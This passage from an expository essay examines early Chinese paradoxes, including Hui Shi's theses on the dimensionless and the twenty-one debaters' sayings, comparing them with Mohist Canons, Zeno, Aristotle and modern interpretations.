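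The *duan* is more likely a point with no size, but the evidence depends partly on editors. Schemmel and Boltz print Canon A61 with the words *wu hou*, "dimensionless", whereas the edition Tian quotes has *wu xu*, "without order". In Canon A55 the Mohists explain that a thing has dimension if it is bigger than something, and that only the *duan* is not bigger than anything. The word *duan* there is Graham's correction.

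The Small One is probably a point too. When Duke Jing asked Yanzi for the largest thing in the world, Yanzi described a giant bird. The duke also asked for the smallest, and Yanzi described a creature that nests and lays its eggs on a mosquito's eyelids, though the eggs must be smaller still. An atom would not be the smallest thing either, because one can always imagine half of it. Hui Shi's definition avoids this problem by ruling out anything smaller, just as his definition of the Great One rules out anything larger.

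The stick paradox may even have been an answer to this thesis, since "Under Heaven" presents the paradoxes as replies to Hui Shi. If every piece has a half, no piece is the smallest. That would refute someone who believes in atoms, but it shows someone who believes in points only that cutting never produces a point.

### Piling up the dimensionless

Thesis 2, "The dimensionless cannot pile up, yet it is a thousand *li* in size," follows naturally if the Small One is a point. Two points placed together are no bigger than one, and adding a third does not increase the size. Yet anything with size seems to consist of points. Harbsmeier derives the paradox this way from thesis 1, adding only the assumption that large things are made of Small Ones.

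Tian takes the dimensionless to be a flat surface. A surface has no thickness, so a stack of surfaces has no height, but a single surface can stretch for a thousand *li*, about 400 km. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of *hou*, "thick", and the grammar, in which the dimensionless thing itself is a thousand *li* in size. It makes the thesis plainly true, but the thesis would still work as a riddle, and the Mohists composed riddles of this sort. In Canon B62 they describe something that stands upright and cannot be laid crosswise, and the answer is a ball.

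The debates of the time somewhat favor reading the dimensionless as a point rather than a surface. By the Mohists' definition in A55, a surface a thousand *li* wide has dimension because it is bigger than a narrower one. Only something like a point has none, so giving it a size of a thousand *li* is a contradiction. The thesis also uses the same word for "big" (*da*) as the Mohists' definition. Critics remembered "the dimensionless" as one of the debaters' notorious topics, which is easier to understand if it was a real puzzle. But the thesis is only ten characters long, and the surface reading remains possible.

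Zeno used nearly the same premise. In a passage preserved by Simplicius, a commentator of the sixth century CE, he argues that a thing without size makes nothing bigger when someone adds it, and concludes that such a thing is nothing at all. Philosophers now discuss a more general puzzle, the paradox of measure. Suppose that a line divides into infinitely many equal parts. If each part has some length, the whole is infinitely long, and if each has none, the whole has no length either. Chen (2023), in *Do Simple Infinitesimal Parts Solve Zeno's Paradox of Measure?*, breaks it into five assumptions:

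- A line divides into smaller and smaller parts without limit.
- If so, it divides into infinitely many parts of equal size.
- Every part has either zero size or at least some finite size.
- The size of a whole is the sum of the sizes of its separate parts.
- Zeros, however many, add up to zero.

Together these contradict the fact that lines have finite lengths, so at least one must be false. Each of the main modern answers rejects a different one.

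| Answer | What it gives up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A line consists of points of zero length (the standard view in mathematics) | The whole is the sum of its parts | Things with size consist of things without size, and some regions can have no measurable size |
| A line consists of smallest parts of finite size | Endless division | Distances in such a space do not seem to match ordinary geometry |
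| A line has no smallest parts at all | Endless division yields infinitely many equal parts | A natural way of developing the idea is inconsistent |
| A line consists of infinitesimal parts, smaller than any finite size but not zero | Every part has zero or finite size | It has both the unmeasurable regions of the standard view and the geometrical problem of finite parts |

The geometrical problem is easiest to see with square tiles. The diagonal of a large square crosses as many tiles as its side does, so if length is measured by counting tiles, they are equally long. In ordinary geometry the diagonal is about 1.41 times as long as the side. Chen developed the infinitesimal answer in detail and concluded that it had no clear advantage over the standard view or finite parts.

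The standard view comes close to thesis 2. Georg Cantor proved that any two line segments contain equally many points, so a one-foot stick, treated as a line, has as many points as a road of a thousand *li*. The road's length therefore cannot come from piling up points, and mathematicians instead specify the distances between them separately. Both halves of the thesis are then true of points, because they do not add up to any size, yet a line of a thousand *li* contains nothing else. Nothing suggests that Hui Shi had this solution, and at most he had seen why simple addition would not work.

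### Linked rings

Some interpreters also use points to explain thesis 8, "linked rings can be taken apart". Harbsmeier suggests that a perfect ring would be a circle with no thickness, and that Hui Shi could have teased an audience by claiming that two such circles come apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version with solid rings. If the rings consist of points and points take up no room, nothing stops one ring from passing through the other. By that reasoning, though, a man could walk through a wall, and there would be no reason to use rings as the example. The encyclopedia calls these explanations highly speculative. Pang Pu, whom Tian quotes, similarly suggests that rings without any gap can still come apart because space itself is something put together.

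A much simpler reading is that one can break the rings, since the thesis does not require them to stay whole. An opponent who objects that breaking does not count has added a condition to "take apart", and Hui Shi could ask where it came from. Yin Wen set a similar trap for the king of Qi over the word "officer". This reading needs no theory of points, and a debater could have won with it in front of an audience, though it may seem too crude for a philosopher.

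### What division was for

Zeno used his arguments to defend his associate Parmenides against critics who ridiculed the idea of a single, indivisible reality. He started from the critics' own beliefs, that there are many things and that they move, and derived consequences just as ridiculous. He therefore borrowed the belief in endless division from his opponents to use against them.

The debaters state endless division as their own claim and draw no further conclusion from it. Nothing in the saying implies that the stick is unreal or that the cutting is an illusion, whereas Parmenides could not have accepted even one cut. The saying would also fit Hui Shi's view of the world as one body, as Fraser interprets it, in which people can divide the whole in countless ways and all the resulting distinctions are real. A stick that is one thing and also as many pieces as anyone cares to make would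 be a good small model of such a world.

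## Motion, names and perception in the twenty-one paradoxes

The halved stick is an exception among the twenty-one paradoxes because a reader can work out its argument from the saying alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fraser uses the Mohist Canons to explain four others and calls the interpretation of the remaining sixteen "largely guesswork".

The Chinese below again comes from the Chinese Text Project, and most of the translations follow Fraser. The notes in parentheses give the most likely reading. A dagger marks sayings that have no reading with real support in another early text. Legge splits sayings 11 and 13 into two each, so he counts twenty-three.

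1. 卵有毛。 Eggs have feathers.† (The down of the unhatched chick.)
2. 雞三足。 A chicken has three feet. (Two feet, plus "foot".)
3. 郢有天下。 Ying possesses the world.† (Ying, the capital of Chu, is part of the world.)
4. 犬可以為羊。 Hounds can be deemed sheep. (Names are conventional.)
5. 馬有卵。 Horses have eggs.† (No plausible reading.)
6. 丁子有尾。 Frogs have tails.† (They were once tadpoles.)
7. 火不熱。 Fire is not hot. (The heat is in us.)
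8. 山出口。 Mountains emerge from mouths.† (Perhaps the word does.)
9. 輪不蹍地。 A wheel does not touch the ground. (Only a point of it does.)
10. 目不見。 The eyes do not see. (People see with them.)
11. 指不至,至不絕。 Pointing does not reach; reaching does not detach.† (Pointing never settles which thing the speaker means.)
12. 龜長於蛇。 A tortoise is longer than a snake. (It lives longer.)
13. 矩不方,規不可以為圓。 The set square is not square; the compass cannot make a circle.† (Real tools are imperfect.)
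14. 鑿不圍枘。 The chisel does not surround its handle.† (No plausible reading.)
15. 飛鳥之景未嘗動也。 The shadow of a flying bird has never moved. (A new shadow keeps replacing the old one.)
16. 鏃矢之疾而有不行不止之時。 Swift as the arrow is, there is a time when it neither moves nor stops. (An instant is too short for either.)
17. 狗非犬。 Dogs are not hounds. (The two names are not always interchangeable.)
18. 黃馬、驪牛三。 A brown horse and a black ox are three. (The two animals, plus something they share or form together.)
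19. 白狗黑。 A white dog is black. (Its eyes are.)
20. 孤駒未嘗有母。 An orphan colt has never had a mother. (While it had one, it was not an orphan.)
21. 一尺之捶,日取其半,萬世不竭。 Take half of a one-foot stick every day, and in ten thousand ages it will not run out. (Half of any length is still a length.)

Graham offers an attractive reading of paradox 13, that a perfect circle is an ideal nobody can achieve in practice. Schemmel and Boltz object that the Canons contain no evidence of ideal figures, and think Graham borrowed the notion from the Greeks. The Mohists explain a square as the plain shape one draws with a set square, so the debaters may simply have been contradicting them.

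### The shadow, the wheel and the arrow

The paradox of the bird's shadow is among the best explained on the list, because the Mohists made almost the same claim. In Canon B17 they say that a shadow does not shift, since it is "made over again" (*gai wei*), and they add that it disappears when light arrives. As the bird flies, it blocks the light from a new patch of ground, where a new shadow forms, and light returns to the old patch. So each shadow stays where it formed until it disappears.

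Fu Yichao and Zhang Zihui make a similar point in *Exploration of the Debate Topic* (2024). They take the saying to be about the identity and replacement of shadows, and deny that it is sophistry. The saying does depend on counting a new shadow at every place, when most people would speak of one shadow that travels. The likely justification is that a shadow is only a place where light is missing, so it has no body to take along as a flying bird does. This explanation also requires the bird to move, so Zeno could not have used it to show that nothing moves.

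The saying about the wheel probably depends on points without size. A perfectly round wheel meets flat ground at a single point, so at any instant almost all of it is off the ground, and the part that touches has no length. In Canon A69 the Mohists say that two things can be adjacent without a gap or overlap only because an end-point has no size, though the word "end-point" is Graham's addition. They would presumably have replied to the debaters that touching at a point is still touching. No early writer is known to have applied the idea to a wheel, so this reading is less secure than the one for the shadow. If this reading is right, the wheel raises the same difficulty as thesis 2, because it touches no length of ground at any instant, yet leaves a track as long as its journey.

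The arrow resembles another of Zeno's arguments against motion, also about an arrow, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs from Aristotle's report:

1. Anything that occupies a space equal to its own size is at rest.
2. At every instant, a flying arrow occupies a space equal to its own size.
3. Time consists of nothing but instants.
4. So the arrow is at rest throughout its flight.

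Step 2 is hard to deny. If the arrow moved during an instant, it would be in one place at the start and another at the end, so the instant would have parts. The usual modern answer rejects step 1. Speed is distance divided by time, and an arrow that travels no distance in no time has a speed of 0/0, which is not a number. Whether the arrow is moving at an instant depends on whether it changes place over some period around that instant. On this view, motion is just being at different places at different times, which some philosophers have found hard to accept.

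The debaters say that an arrow is at some time neither moving nor at rest, which is closer to Aristotle's view than to Zeno's claim that it is at rest at every instant. In the sixth book of the *Physics*, Aristotle argues that nothing can move in an instant. If a fast arrow covered some distance in an instant, a slower one would cover less, and the fast one would cover that shorter distance in only part of the instant, which is impossible because an instant has no parts. Nothing can rest in an instant either, because to rest is to be in the same place as before, and there is no "before" within an instant.

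A similar argument can be built entirely from ideas the Mohists held. In Canon A50 they say that stopping involves duration, and they give an arrow passing a pillar as an example of not stopping that has no duration. In Canon B64, whose Chinese text appears in Chinese Notes' *Mozi*, they say that travelling a length takes duration. If both travelling and stopping take time, the arrow can do neither at the instant when it passes the pillar. The Mohists do not draw this conclusion themselves, and A50 is very compressed.

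Fraser tentatively suggests a different moment, when the archer has just released the string and the arrow has not yet moved. Rest ends and motion begins at that instant, much as the sun's climb ends and its descent begins at noon in thesis 4. But the debaters mention the arrow's swiftness, and at the moment of release it has no speed.

Rošker (2022), in *Comparing Logical Paradoxes through the Method of Sublation*, compares Zeno's arrow with the debaters' arrow and traces the difference to opposite assumptions. Zeno assumed that reality is one and unchanging, whereas the Chinese saying assumes a world of constant change. Rošker then uses a comment by Sima Biao, who distinguished the arrow's form, which is still, from its force, which moves. This makes the arrow both moving and still, but in the saying it is neither. To get from "both" to "neither", Rošker turns to a Mohist example. A herd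 of oxen and horses is neither a herd of oxen nor a herd of horses. Likewise, a moment that contains both motion and rest is neither a moment of pure motion nor one of pure rest. The weakness of this argument is that it relies on the word "pure", which the debaters do not use.

Rošker also reports Dan Lusthaus's suggestion that the saying is about the arrowhead, which is fixed relative to the shaft but moves relative to the ground. This too would make the arrowhead both moving and at rest, rather than neither. It also doesn't explain "there is a time", because the head is always fixed to the shaft.

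Like many modern writers, Rošker mistakenly credits the arrow paradox to Hui Shi, when it belongs to his opponents. "Under Heaven" names only two of these debaters, Huan Tuan and Gongsun Long, and connects neither to a particular saying. Rošker's interpretation relies on Hui Shi's view that everything depends on the point of observation, which his opponents may not have shared.

### Dogs, hounds and horses

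The Mohists use *gou* and *quan*, the two words in "Dogs are not hounds", as a stock example of two names for the same animals. In Canon B40 they explain that someone who knows dogs, but does not know that both names are for the same animals, can say without error that he does not know hounds. In Canon B54 they say that a dog is a hound, but allow the statement that killing dogs is not killing hounds.

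The first of these cases is familiar in modern philosophy. A reader may know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did, but it would be a mistake to conclude that Twain was not Clemens, since they were the same man. The debaters may have made the same mistake about dogs and hounds, or joked about it, by keeping the surprising denial and dropping the context that made it acceptable.

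Gongsun Long's "A white horse is not a horse" probably relies on "same" having several senses, as a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests. He argued that "horse" names a shape and "white" names a colour, so "white horse" is not the same as "horse". In Chinese, however, the sentence would normally mean that a white horse does not count as a horse, which is absurd.

In *Nondeductive Argumentation and the Art of Chinese Philosophy*, Goldin takes "Hounds can be deemed sheep" to mean that people could call dogs "sheep", since the word "dog" has nothing to do with the nature of the animal. Xunzi, who opposed the debaters, also thought that no name is right in itself and that names become right through agreement and custom. So the idea was known at the time, though nothing else connects it with this saying. Xunzi added that a name is wrong if it departs from what was agreed. He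 would therefore have accepted that people might have called dogs "sheep", but not that a debater could do so once the names were agreed.

The paradox that a white dog is black also has a Mohist parallel. In their essay "Lesser Selection", the Mohists point out that we call a horse blind if its eyes are blind, but we do not call it big if its eyes are big. Usage decides which features of a part we may ascribe to the whole animal. A white dog with black eyes would be black only if we treated colour like blindness, and in ordinary speech we do not.

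A late explanation of the orphan colt paradox appears in the *Liezi*, where a defender of Gongsun Long says of an orphan calf that when it had a mother, it was not an orphan calf. The paradox depends on applying the description "orphan" to the animal's whole life, including the time before its mother died.

### Three feet and three ears

The closest parallel to the three-footed chicken is a story about Gongsun Long in the *Annals of Lü Buwei*, which Harbsmeier translates. At the palace of the Lord of Pingyuan, Gongsun Long argued that a man named Zang had three ears. His opponent Kong Chuan, a descendant of Confucius, could not answer him and left. The next day the lord praised Gongsun Long's skill. Kong Chuan agreed that Gongsun Long had almost given Zang three ears. But he asked whether the lord would prefer the claim that Zang had three ears, which was hard to maintain and wrong, or the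 claim that he had two, which was easy to maintain and right.

The *Annals* does not record Gongsun Long's argument, but a chapter of the *Gongsun Longzi*, the book that bears his name, contains an argument that a chicken has three feet. Speaking of a chicken's foot gives one, counting its feet gives two, and two and one make three. The same method gives an ox five feet and would give Zang three ears. However, Harbsmeier thinks that only two of the book's chapters, not including this one, can plausibly be Gongsun Long's, and he accepts Graham's arguments that the rest date from the fourth to sixth centuries CE. The passage may therefore be a later writer's guess at the meaning of the paradox. It is still a good guess, because it explains both the feet and the ears by one simple error, adding the answer to "What does it have?" to the answer to "How many?"

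The brown horse and black ox could make three in a similar way. The Mohists counted "ox-horse" as one thing, so a debater could list the horse, the ox and the ox-horse. Fraser suggests instead that the third item is colour, which both animals have. This would explain why the debaters mention that the horse is brown and the ox black.

### Fire and the eyes

"Fire is not hot" may mean that the heat we feel from a fire is in us, not in the fire. Canon B47 looks like a reply. The Mohists begin with "Fire is hot" and say that when we call the fire hot, we do not take its heat to belong to us. Fraser admits that their argument is unclear. Their point may be that heat is one of the features by which people recognise fire, so anyone who calls something fire already treats it as hot.

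He also mentions another reading, modelled on the white horse argument. Fire is not the same as what is hot, since other things are hot too, and so "fire is not hot". But this reading does not explain why the Mohists asked whether the heat belongs to us. Their reply makes much better sense if somebody had said that it does.

The Mohists agreed with the debaters about the eyes. They say in Canon B46 that a person sees by means of the eyes, and the eyes see by means of fire, meaning its light, but the fire does not see. They compare seeing by means of the eyes to seeing by means of the fire. So the person sees, using the eyes. Xunzi similarly held that the heart-mind uses the eyes to tell shapes and surfaces apart. The Mohists' comparison is imperfect, because saying that the eyes see by means of the fire implies that the eyes do see.

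### Wordplay and entertainment

Goldin suggests more generally that many of the paradoxes are true if a key word is taken in an unexpected sense. A tortoise is "longer" than a snake because *chang*, "long", can also mean long-lived. The Mohists' question "Which is longer, wood or night?" gives this reading some support, because it also compares length in space with length in time. Debaters were evidently not the only people who used this technique, since Goldin also finds it in the *Laozi*, where the highest virtue "is not virtuous" because the second "virtue" means only what society mistakes for virtue.

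The account works well for the tortoise and the white horse, and reasonably well for the sayings about counting, where "three" covers things that nobody would normally add together. It works badly for the sayings about motion, because no word changes its sense in the one about the stick, and the one about the bird's shadow depends on what a shadow is. Also, with enough freedom to reinterpret words, one could make almost any false sentence true, so the fact that a shift of sense would make a paradox true is not much evidence that its author intended one. The tortoise is a strong case because *chang* had both senses and the Mohists discussed the confusion between them. There is no comparable evidence for "Horses have eggs."

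Harbsmeier starts from the occasion on which a paradox was argued rather than from its wording. He describes Gongsun Long as an intellectual entertainer at the Lord of Pingyuan's court, who would announce an outrageous thesis and defend it against all comers. Like a magician's trick, the argument loses its charm once someone explains it. Harbsmeier does not think this rules out a serious interest in language, and he believes people recorded Hui Shi's sayings for their entertainment value as well.

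Some evidence supports extending this to the twenty-one paradoxes. "Under Heaven" says that the debaters enjoyed such sayings together, and that they could defeat people in argument but not win over their minds. Kong Chuan reacted this way to the three ears. An entertainer would also have good reason to say "A chicken has three feet" and explain it later. But the stories about performances at court concern Gongsun Long, and nobody knows how many of the sayings were his. The Mohists, whom Harbsmeier himself calls "dead serious" about logic, held that shadows do not move and came close to saying that eyes do not see. At least those two paradoxes were also serious opinions, even if a debater could amuse a court with them.
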